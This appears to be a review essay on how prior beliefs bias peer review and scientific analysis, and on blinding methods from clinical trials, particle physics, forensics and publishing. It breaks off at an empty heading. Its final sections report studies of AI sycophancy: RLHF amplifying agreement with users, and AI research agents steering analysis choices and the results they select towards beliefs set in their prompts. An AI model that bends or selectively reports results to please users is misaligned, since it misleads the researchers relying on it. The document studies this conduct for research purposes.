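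Mahoney randomly assigned the reviewers to five versions of the manuscript with the same introduction and methods. One had results that supported the behaviourist view, and another had the opposite results, which he produced by swapping the data and labels for two groups of children. A third had no results and served as a comparison. The other two had ambiguous results, and their discussions favoured opposite sides.

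He received 67 reviews. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they contradicted it. Reviewers who saw no results gave the same methods an average of 3.4. Reviewers of the supportive version usually recommended acceptance with moderate revisions, while the average reviewer of the contrary version wanted major revisions or rejection.

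The experiment was small, and Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal. Boudreau points out that chance differences between the groups could have produced some of the gap, and that the reviewers may not all have held the same view. One reviewer who saw no results wrote that the study would merit publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse, the result Mahoney assumed these reviewers would dislike. The reviewers also overestimated their agreement on the quality of the methods. They predicted .69, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the actual figure was .03.

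According to MacCoun, Jonathan Koehler dealt with the problem of unknown beliefs in 1993 by giving people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues. He then showed them studies of high or low quality. They rated studies that agreed with these beliefs more favourably, and the effect was larger when the belief was strong. Because Koehler had created the beliefs himself, differences in training or experience could not explain the result.

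Koehler then turned to experts who openly disagreed. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (ersby, 2013) reports that he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. They judged an invented telepathy experiment in which one person tries to identify what another is seeing. Koehler varied the experiment's result and its quality, including how well the two people were separated and whether the experiment's judges were blind. Both groups gave higher ratings when the result agreed with their beliefs. This tendency appeared somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < .10).

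The written comments followed a different pattern. Most were negative, and the better version of the experiment did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the worse one. Sceptics criticised the better version less, while parapsychologists criticised both about equally. ersby suggests that sceptics who gave a good study a low mark may have struggled to explain the mark in detail.

In a larger experiment in 2010, Hergovich, Schott and Burger used the claim that astrology can predict behaviour, which most scientists have good reason to doubt. They asked 711 academic psychologists about their beliefs, including belief in astrology, and had them judge a short research abstract. The abstract described an attempt to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol or sharing money, from either standard personality traits or astrological factors. The researchers also varied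 the study's quality and whether the prediction worked, making 12 versions. The psychologists tended to rate the study's quality higher when the results matched their expectations, as when the astrological prediction failed.

In the versions where the main predictors failed, they significantly predicted 2 of the 40 behaviours, about as many as expected by chance. In the successful versions, they predicted 15. If a horoscope seems to predict 15 kinds of behaviour, a psychologist can reasonably suspect a flaw that the abstract does not mention.

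In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people state what they expected a study to find before they read the report. The participants rated the method higher when the result confirmed their expectation, and they also found such a result more obvious, important and interesting. Because Masnick and Zimmerman recorded each person's belief in advance, they didn't have to guess it, as Mahoney did with his reviewers.

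None of these ratings alone can show that reviewers gave their beliefs too much weight. As in the laboratory example, a reasonable judge would also rate identical methods differently, and a stronger belief would produce a larger gap. Koehler's first experiment shows that beliefs cause the difference, but not that the difference is excessive. His experts on the two sides disagreed about the same evidence, but MacCoun notes that such a disagreement does not reveal which side is right, and both could be wrong. Hahn and Harris (2014) compare people's judgements with formal standards of this kind and critically examine the evidence that people believe what they want to believe.

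### Errors that reviewers missed

Planted errors provide a better test, because they are in the text whatever the results are. A reviewer's belief may still affect how hard she looks for the errors.

The manuscript Mahoney sent to reviewers mistakenly said that the experimenters had divided eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible, and the results showed data for 12. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw supportive results pointed out the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw contrary results. Among those who saw no results, and so had only the first clue, 5 of 14 noticed it. This suggests that reviewers became more careful when results were unwelcome, to a greater extent than they became less careful when results were welcome.

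The groups were so small that the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more reviewer of the supportive version had noticed the mistake. The two ambiguous versions also showed the reverse pattern. Seven of 13 reviewers noticed the mistake when the discussion favoured behaviourism, and 4 of 14 noticed it when the discussion opposed behaviourism.

Emerson, Leopold and colleagues published a much larger test in 2010. They wrote two versions of a manuscript about an invented trial, which compared two ways of using antibiotics to prevent infection after surgery. One treatment had an advantage in the first version, while the second showed no clear difference. They planted the same five errors in both. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, they chose a question on which doctors were divided, so that either answer would be equally relevant to patients. Reviewers at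 two orthopaedic journals had agreed that they might be sent a test manuscript during the year, but did not know which manuscript it was.

Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a report. They recommended publication in 97.3% of cases for the positive version and 80.0% for the no-difference version. On average, they found 0.41 of the five errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They also scored the positive version's methods higher (8.24 compared with 7.53), although the methods sections were identical.

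Of the four main experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of uneven scrutiny, but it does not show that the reviewers' beliefs were the cause. Nobody asked the reviewers which result they expected, and they may have preferred a positive finding because it seemed more useful or interesting. To separate bias from reasonable use of a prior, an experiment would have to record each reviewer's belief, assign the results at random, plant the same errors in every version and ask how confident the reviewer was afterwards. Researchers could then compare that confidence with what the reviewer's belief and rate of catching errors would justify. Mahoney, Koehler, Hergovich and Emerson each did only part of this.

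The size of the effect also varies. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of Emerson's reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, described in Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results*, Elson, Huff and Utz sent dummy submissions to reviewers for a psychology conference and found a smaller preference for significant results than most earlier experiments had.

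Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) examined real submissions to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and found that it accepted positive and other studies at similar rates. This may be compatible with Emerson's result at the same journal, because editors make the final decision and may correct for a reviewer's preference. Researchers may also submit a study without a positive finding only when it is unusually strong, in which case similar acceptance rates could hide a bias against such studies. Okike and colleagues thought that orthopaedic journals might publish so few of these studies largely because researchers submitted so few, and urged researchers to submit more.

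## Blinding methods and how much they reduce error

Blinding means withholding information that could bias a reviewer's judgement until she has recorded that judgement. If she does not know a study's result, she cannot be lenient about the method because she likes the result. She can still apply her prior belief when she learns the result, but she is less likely to count that belief twice because she has already assessed the method.

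Fields differ in what they hide and who holds the key, meaning the hidden information or the means of recovering it.

| Method | Hidden information | Hidden from | Until | Key holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind outcome assessment | Which treatment each patient or animal received | The person rating the outcome | They record the rating | A trial office or a colleague who does no rating |
| Secret offset | The true value of the result | The analysts | They fix the analysis | Software, or people outside the analysis |
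| Closed signal region | The data in which an effect would appear | The analysts | They fix the selection rules | The research group, often by a promise not to look |
| Added false data | Which events are false | The analysts | They fix the selection rules | Whoever added the events |
| Planted test | Whether an item is a test, or where its errors are | The analysts or reviewers | They give their verdict | A small team |
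| Sequential unmasking | The suspect's data and other details of the case | The forensic examiner | She records what the evidence shows | A case manager |
| Registered Report | The results, which do not exist yet | Reviewers, editors and authors | The journal accepts the plan | Nobody |
| Anonymous submission | The authors' names and institutions | The reviewers | They submit their reviews | The editor |

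### Blind outcome assessment

A surgeon who knows which patients had the new operation may think their scars look slightly better. A trial can avoid this by having someone who does not know which operation each patient had rate the scars. Double-blind trials usually hide the treatment from the patients too.

The most direct way to measure the benefit of blinding is to have the same patients rated by two people, only one of whom knows the treatments. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) analysed 21 randomised trials that had done this, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed.

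The comparison of blinded and unblinded ratings used odds ratios, meaning the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one. Suppose half of the untreated patients fail to heal. If the blinded odds ratio is 0.80, blinded assessors would judge that 44% of treated patients failed to heal. The unblinded odds ratio would then be 0.51, and unblinded assessors would put the figure at 34%.

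In a typical trial, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the ratings of only 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors counted 35% fewer treatment failures than blinded assessors in the group that received the new treatment, and 18% fewer in the control group. Two raters can therefore agree on most cases and still reach noticeably different conclusions about the treatment.

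Observer bias may also favour the older treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, studied outcomes such as the time before a disease gets worse. In seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard control, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by about 27%. In four other trials, which compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the older intravenous form, unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous form, although chance could explain the difference. If the tendency is real, these assessors probably expected the intravenous form to work better, and a general preference for new treatments would not explain their ratings.

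Blinding fails when the assessor can work out the treatment. In one trial, X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment. A patient may also mention the treatment or have a side effect that reveals it.

Biologists outside medicine blind their observers less often. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, looked for pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. For 73 of 93 blind studies, the first comparable paper they found was unblinded. The unblinded study had the larger effect in 53 of the 83 pairs for which they could calculate effect sizes. After adjustment, the unblinded effects were larger by 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.025 to 0.55), or about 27%.

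Holman and colleagues also used software to extract p-values from thousands of life-science papers. Papers that did not mention blinding reported a higher share of significant results, but the exact p-values showed no clear difference. Both analyses compare different studies, so other differences between blinded and unblinded studies could explain part of the gap.

### Why the MetaBLIND study found no average difference

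One large study of blinding in trials seems to contradict these results. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, compared blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, each of which combined several trials on one question. On average, the unblinded trials did not report larger benefits. This held for blinding of patients, of healthcare staff and of the people rating outcomes.

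The table compares their result for outcome assessors with three other estimates. A ratio below 1 means unblinded assessment made the treatment look better. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled earlier studies of both designs.

| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) | Two ratings of the same patients, 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
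| Pitre and colleagues, three studies | Two ratings within the same trials, 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues, 12 studies | Blinded trials with unblinded trials, 1,579 trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Blinded trials with unblinded trials, 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

When a blinded and an unblinded assessor rate the same patients, the treatment and the quality of the trial are also the same for both. Patients, treatment and trial quality can all differ between separate trials. Suppose that using unblinded assessors multiplies the odds ratio by 0.8, but that the unblinded trials also accepted a wider range of patients and supervised treatment less strictly, which weakened the real benefit and multiplied the odds ratio by 1.25. The two changes would cancel out, and blinding would seem to make no difference.

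Moustgaard and colleagues mention this possibility, but they expected differences in trial quality to exaggerate the benefit of blinding. Trials with blinded assessors were more likely to conceal which group the next patient would join, which prevents another kind of bias. Adjusting for this difference barely changed the result.

They may also have put some trials in the wrong group. They counted assessors as blinded in placebo-controlled drug trials described as double-blind, unless otherwise reported. Some of these assessors may have known or guessed the treatment, and misclassifying trials this way usually moves the ratio towards 1.

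The studies with two ratings are also limited, because few trials pay for a second set of assessors. The organisers who do may be the ones most worried about bias, so the average bias in their trials could be higher than in medicine as a whole.

If expectations affect ratings, the bias should be largest where ratings depend most on judgement. In the 2012 study, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although the trend was not statistically significant. Moustgaard and colleagues found the opposite order, with ratios of 0.94, 1.05 and 1.10 for outcomes of low, moderate and high subjectivity, but the intervals were wide and overlapped.

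A ratio of 0.90 lies inside all four intervals in the table, so the estimates are less contradictory than they look. Pitre and colleagues also report an adjusted ratio of 1.04 for comparisons between trials, but it comes from a single study with the same numbers of meta-analyses (46) and trials (397) as MetaBLIND, so it is not independent support for a null result.

Other evidence suggests that the type of outcome matters. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared local doctors, who knew the treatments, with central reviewers of the same outcomes. The local doctors' assessments made drugs look about 5% better at delaying cancer growth, but no better at shrinking tumours. Most of these trials probably used standard criteria for reading scans, which leave less room for judgement than a general impression of how a patient is doing.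 But many trials that used both kinds of reviewer published only one set of results, and 42 of the 114 reports did not make clear whether the central reviewers were blind.

For side effects, comparisons between trials can show a large difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) gives a ratio of 0.68 for trials that did not blind their participants, so these trials made drugs look safer.

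Trials with both blinded and unblinded ratings are the best evidence that knowing the treatment changes what an assessor records, but they do not justify assuming that every unblinded trial exaggerates its odds ratio by 36%. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where possible.

### Blind analysis in physics

Blinding the assessor protects the measurements, but analysts can still bias a result after the data are complete. The physicists Birge described, for example, stopped looking for faults when their number came close to the accepted one. Blind analysis addresses this problem by having analysts settle their method while the true result is hidden or altered.

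An early case of blind analysis was Frank Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in the 1930s. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus, and he asked his machinist to make it close to 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact value. As Roodman recounts in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Dunnington measured the angle accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

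Physicists now usually use software to do what Dunnington's machinist did. The program adds a fixed secret number to the result, and the analysts see only the sum. Suppose two teams analyse the same data on a quantity with an accepted value of 500.0. Both use an analysis with the same three faults, and the correct answer from these data is 497.3. The second team's software adds an offset of +7.3, chosen at random between −20 and +20.

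| Step | Team without blinding sees | Blinded team sees |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 496.2 | 503.5 |
| Corrects the calibration (+1.9) | 498.1 | 505.4 |
| Corrects the background (+1.6) | 499.7 | 507.0 |
| Corrects the timing (−2.4) | Has already stopped | 504.6 |
| Publishes | 499.7 | 504.6 − 7.3 = 497.3 |

The first team stops at 499.7 because it is so close to 500.0, but it has missed a correction, even though the ones it made are right. The blinded team can see how much each correction changes the result, because the offset stays the same. It can't see whether the result is getting closer to 500.0, so it needs another criterion for stopping, such as completing its list of checks.

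The blinded team can still see that a correction raises the result, and someone who hopes for a high value might welcome that. In the KTeV experiment, which studied particles called kaons, the software either reversed the sign of the result or left it unchanged before adding the offset, without showing the analysts which. They therefore could not tell whether a correction raised or lowered the actual result.

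The offset has to be large compared with any disagreement the analysts might care about. An offset of at most 0.5 would not have stopped the team in the example from noticing that its result was near 500.0. The method also fails if analysts can calculate the offset, for instance by running the same program on a quantity whose value they know. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) recommends choosing a method to suit each experiment and making sure nobody can release the result by accident.

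Blinding gives stronger protection when people outside the research group hold the information needed to reverse it. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon, two physicists from outside the collaboration set the experiment's clock to a slightly wrong frequency and kept that frequency secret. The analysts needed it to calculate the true result, and they received it only after agreeing that their analysis was finished.

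Experiments that look for a new particle often count unusual events, and analysts who choose the selection rules after seeing the events can easily include a few extra ones. They can instead close off the signal region, the part of the data where the particle would appear. *A Direct Detection Search for Hidden Sector New Particles* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which the region is a box defined by two measured quantities. Before opening the box, the analysts use other data to choose their selection rules and to estimate how many ordinary events should fall inside it.

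Another approach is to develop the analysis on a small part of the data and apply it unchanged to the rest. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that the analysts have to leave out the data they practised on for the result to be fully blind. It also notes that keeping a region of the data closed depends on the good faith of people who could look inside it.

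**Added false data.** Hiding a region of the data also stops analysts from noticing faults that affect only the events inside it. LUX, a dark matter experiment in South Dakota, avoided this problem by mixing false events into the real data. Analysts could inspect every event but did not know which were false until they had finalized their selection rules. This method works only if the false events look real enough.

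Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter (2015), in *Blind analysis*, argued that psychologists, biologists and social scientists should use blind analysis. They suggested hiding results by adding random noise to data, shifting values or swapping the labels of groups. In a drug trial, for example, analysts could decide which patients to exclude without knowing which group had received the drug. Unlike a plan written before anyone has seen the data, this method lets analysts respond to unexpected problems in the data while the answer is still hidden.

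There is much less evidence about the benefit of blind analysis than about that of blind assessment. Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, showed how published values of several quantities had changed over time, but they could not establish that bias was the cause. They recommended blinding because it removes even the possibility of bias. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) objects that the large jumps in those values came with large improvements in accuracy, so a change of technique explains them better than bias does. It calls blind analysis "overkill" for a problem that may not exist, because hiding data makes it harder to find faults and notice unexpected events.

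*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* gives a different kind of evidence for bias. Measurements at two particle colliders, LEP and the SLC, agreed with one another and with the accepted theory more closely than expected from their stated errors. The physicists may have kept looking for mistakes until their results agreed, or they may have overestimated their errors.

The objection that blinding is burdensome is fair when a group is still learning how its instrument behaves, and partial blinding can help at that stage. The objection is weaker for a late measurement of a disputed quantity, because by then many people know which number they hope to see.

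### Planted tests

A planted test is an item with a known answer, placed among real ones to measure how well people detect signals or errors. It shows how often people make the kind of mistake that blinding is meant to prevent.

The best-known case in physics comes from LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. A small team had permission to secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave. The other scientists knew this could happen but not when it would.

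On 16 September 2010, LIGO and its Italian partner Virgo recorded a strong signal that was a test, though the scientists analyzing it didn't know that. They nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of Canis Major. They estimated that noise would produce such a signal only about once in 7,000 years, and they spent months checking it and writing a paper announcing a discovery. They learned it was a test in March 2011, when the leaders opened a sealed envelope in front of the collaboration.

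The test showed that the group could find a signal and agree on what it was, but because it used only one strong signal, it could not show how many weak ones they would miss. In an earlier test in 2007, the analysts noticed a weaker signal but were not confident enough to claim a detection. Neither test measured how often the group would mistake noise for a wave, because both contained a signal.

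Planted signals also have drawbacks. The Big Dog took up months of work, and people may take an exciting signal less seriously if it could be a test. The key holders must be able to prove that a real signal is not one of theirs. When LIGO recorded its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, its scientists had to confirm that nobody had planted it.

In peer review, experimenters plant errors instead of signals. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn planted eight errors in a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. The 221 reviewers who replied mentioned about two of the eight errors on average.

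Neither hiding the authors' names nor having reviewers sign their reports made reviewers better at finding the errors. Those who did not know the authors' names found an average of 1.7 or 2.1 errors, depending on whether they signed, while the other groups found 1.8 or 1.9. A group that did not know it was in an experiment did no better or worse than the comparable group that knew.

Training reviewers has not helped much either. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of several papers. *BMJ* reviewers found an average of about 2.6 errors in the first paper, and a short training course improved this only slightly.

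Reviewers may find even fewer of the mistakes in real papers, because experimenters plant errors they already know how to recognise. Real mistakes may be subtler, or may appear only in data the reviewers never see.

A single average can also hide uneven scrutiny, unless the experimenter plants similar errors in expected and unexpected results and counts them separately.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

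Forensic examiners usually need the suspect's data at some point, because they have to compare it with evidence from the crime scene. Sequential unmasking therefore controls the order in which they see information.

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that examiners had used details of Mayfield's print to interpret unclear parts of the print from Madrid. They then treated the resulting similarities as evidence of a match, which amounts to counting a prior belief twice.

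In *Sequential unmasking* (2008), Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a procedure to keep analysts' expectations from influencing how they interpret DNA evidence. The analyst first interprets the sample from the crime scene and records which genetic profiles could have contributed to it. She then sees the profiles of people expected to be in the sample, such as the victim, and sees the suspect's profile last. A case manager who knows the whole file decides what to pass on and when. The analyst does not need to know about a confession or an eyewitness.

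Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, tested how much knowing case details might affect DNA analysts' conclusions. In a real gang-rape case, two analysts who knew the details had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a DNA sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without those details. Twelve excluded the suspect, four said the evidence was inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion.

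The result suggests but doesn't prove that the details of the case influenced the original analysts, because those analysts came from a different laboratory and the 17 newcomers also disagreed with one another. A stronger experiment would assign examiners at random to see or not see the details. It would also use samples with known answers, since the newcomers' majority could be wrong.

These experiments suggest that context can change a conclusion, but they do not measure how many errors sequential unmasking prevents in a working laboratory. The procedure can fail if the evidence reveals the context, for example when a threatening note is the sample for handwriting analysis. An examiner may also change her first reading after seeing the suspect's data. A later version of the method permits some changes, but she must keep the original record and explain each change so that others can judge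 whether it is reasonable.

### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, reviewers similarly assess the question, methods and planned analysis before the researchers collect data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow it. The reviewers therefore cannot rate the methods lower because they dislike the result, as Mahoney's reviewers seem to have done.

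*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

This gap is large, but reviewers' bias is only one possible cause. Researchers writing ordinary papers can try several analyses and report the one that works, or leave disappointing studies unpublished. They may also choose the new format for riskier hypotheses, or to repeat a finding they already doubt. The comparison cannot separate these causes, although the new format should reduce selective reporting and the number of unpublished studies as well as reviewers' bias.

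Fewer positive results are an improvement only if the studies are no worse. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, asked 353 researchers to review published Registered Reports and standard papers. On a scale from −4 to +4, the reviewers rated the methods of Registered Reports about one point more rigorous on average, and they saw no clear difference in novelty. The studies were not randomly assigned to a format, so the difference in rigor may reflect more careful researchers preferring Registered Reports.

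The method fails if the authors have secretly collected the data already, because they can then write a plan that fits the results. Reviewers also see the results at a second stage, when they check whether the authors followed the plan, and they could use a small departure to object to a finding they dislike. The journal's promise limits this, but an editor has to enforce it.

### Hiding the authors' identity

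Anonymous submission removes expectations about a paper's source, but not about its result. A reviewer who does not know that a famous scientist wrote the paper can still prefer its result to the opposite one.

In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested whether seeing authors' names affected reviewers' recommendations at a computer-science conference. Each paper had two reviewers who could see the names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by about 1.6 for papers by famous authors or authors from top universities, and by 2.1 for papers from top companies.

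In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name. The experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so the usual effect of author names is probably smaller.

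In the *BMJ* experiment by Godlee and colleagues, hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, although the estimate was imprecise. Anonymity can therefore help or hurt a paper, depending on who wrote it. In the experiment, it changed reviewers' recommendations but did not help them find more errors. This fits a pattern in the 52 peer-review experiments that Boudreau examined, concluding that evaluations depend partly on what information stands out to reviewers, while many attempts to improve reviewing have little effect on their core judgements.

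Authors' names can also influence AI judges. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, review ten published papers with invented author names or no names. It recommended rejection in 6.7% of reviews without names and 5.0% of those with names. Papers attributed to authors from less prestigious universities fared slightly worse than those attributed to authors from elite ones.

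Anonymity fails when a reviewer recognises the work from its topic, its style or an earlier version online. Howell and colleagues removed the names from their ten papers, but the model still correctly identified who wrote six of them. It could do so until the researchers also reworded the titles and abstracts.

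## How AI systems come to produce the expected result

Blinding hides the expected result from the person judging the actual one, but it helps less if the expectation has already shaped that result. An AI research agent often receives the expected answer in its instructions, before it opens the data. The usual way of training language models can also make the agent more likely to return that answer.

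### How training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

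An AI system can learn to agree with users without anyone asking it to. An answer that supports the user's view often looks better to a rater, and the rater's choice does not show whether the answer won for being correct or for being agreeable. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters preferred agreeable answers to correct ones at a significant rate. A reward model trained on such choices then gives higher scores to agreement.

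A small preference among raters can have a large effect. In a common mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of giving one answer instead of another by:

e^(d/β)

Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model learns to score the agreeing answer higher by a difference d of about ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(d/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4, so a model that used to agree in half of these cases would now agree in 88%. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, and developers reward other qualities too, so the example shows only how amplification can happen. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites studies in which some kinds of sycophancy did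 get stronger after this training.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because comparing two answers cannot show whether the preferred one is better or only more agreeable. That seems too pessimistic, since developers can change more than the amount of data. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which the newest models are less sycophantic. It also describes an agent for sorting sales leads that accepted a salesperson's word in nearly every case where the company's records contradicted it.

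Both findings can be true because sycophancy covers several behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use the word for agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism, among other things. A model can improve on one of these behaviours and not on another. Developers can also reward a model directly for correct answers when they have an answer key, but there is no key for a new analysis of survey data.

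### How a prompt reveals the hoped-for answer

A scientist can reveal what she hopes to find without stating an opinion. If she asks whether immigration *reduces* support for welfare, she has named a direction. She might also mention that the result is for a grant application or complain that the coefficient in the last run had the wrong sign.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested this kind of cue using data with known true effects. The prompts made the user's goals clear without stating a belief. The models' estimates moved away from the true effects and towards those goals. A model can therefore pass a test for agreement with a user's false opinions and still bias an analysis towards the user's goals.

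An agent can pick up the expected answer from the person asking the question, as the horse Clever Hans did. Unlike Hans, who could not do arithmetic, an agent can also carry out a competent analysis that leads to that answer.

An agent can also mislead by choosing which true things to report. In a well-known puzzle, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "increasing even numbers" and then sees only examples such as 8, 10, 12 will grow more confident, even if the rule is "any increasing numbers". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that examples chosen to fit a hypothesis raise confidence in it without bringing a person closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, 557 people worked on a version of the puzzle with AI agents. Agents with ordinary model behaviour hindered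 discovery and inflated confidence about as much as agents explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. A scientist who sees only the analyses that fit her hypothesis is in a similar position, although the experiment tested a puzzle rather than a scientific result.

### The forking-paths experiment

The immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues is the most detailed study of how a belief written into a prompt comes to affect a scientific result. For each of their four questions, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs. On immigration and coffee, where researchers disagree about the direction of an effect, one persona was for and the other against. On social media and gut bacteria, where researchers disagree about whether an effect exists, one was a believer and the other a sceptic.

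Twenty agents received each persona, for a total of 160. All of them used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Each agent chose which analysis to report from 100 specifications, each a complete set of choices about the outcome, sample, controls and statistical method.

The persona in the agents' standing instructions described a scientist with strong views on the subject who trusts their own judgement about which findings are most credible. The task instructions also included a reminder to "recall your perspective" at the start of every round. Miao and colleagues describe this prompting as only stating a belief, but the reminders made it a stronger cue.

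Earlier, 42 human research teams with known views on immigration had analysed the same survey data. They estimated how much support for welfare changes with each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The estimates of the AI agents with opposing personas differed by 0.020, which Miao and colleagues calculated as 72% of the human gap.

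The average Z statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the two groups of humans. A Z statistic divides an estimate by its standard error, so values farther from zero indicate stronger statistical evidence. An evaluator who judges a result mainly by its statistical significance would find the agents' opposing reports more convincing than the humans'.

Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any true relation. A gap of 0.008 remained between the two groups. Both groups had the same shuffled data, so the gap must have come from their choices.

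**Exploration.** The agents could measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (recent migration). Miao and colleagues examined how such choices affected the results in 4,392 specifications that had passed review, including some from agents with no stated belief. With the other choices held constant, using a stock multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, and using a flow multiplied them by 5.3. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using a flow were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents, and their odds of using a stock were 0.62 times as high. Across all the analytical choices, pro-immigration agents tended to prefer those that gave more positive results (a correlation of 0.72).

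The agents' results diverged only after the first round, and the agents did not always pick the option that most favored their side. One pro-immigration agent responded to a negative result by proposing controls for differences between countries, a method that on average made a positive estimate slightly less likely. Its note shows that it was looking for a reason to doubt an unwelcome result, which it could do without knowing how to get a welcome one.

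Of the 4,392 specifications, 71% gave a negative estimate, so an agent that drew 100 at random would have about 29 positive ones to choose from. The agents' final selections favoured their assigned beliefs. In all four questions, both exploration and selection contributed substantially to the gap.

The gap was similar when Miao and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 instead, and when they told every agent in advance exactly which quantity to estimate. The gap therefore did not depend on the agents being free to redefine the question.

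The AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses, and human experts passed 31 of 40 by majority vote. The experts knew neither the assigned belief nor that an AI had done the work. These pass rates are a little less impressive than they seem, because another AI agent had already checked every analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. Reviewers were also instructed to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even if they would have chosen a different one. Individual experts passed 69% on average, compared with 78% by majority vote.

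Each summary described only one specification, so the reviewers could not see that an agent had preferred flows to stocks. Comparing a report with many alternatives would reveal such a preference, and Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for this, the m-value.

### Experiments that found smaller effects

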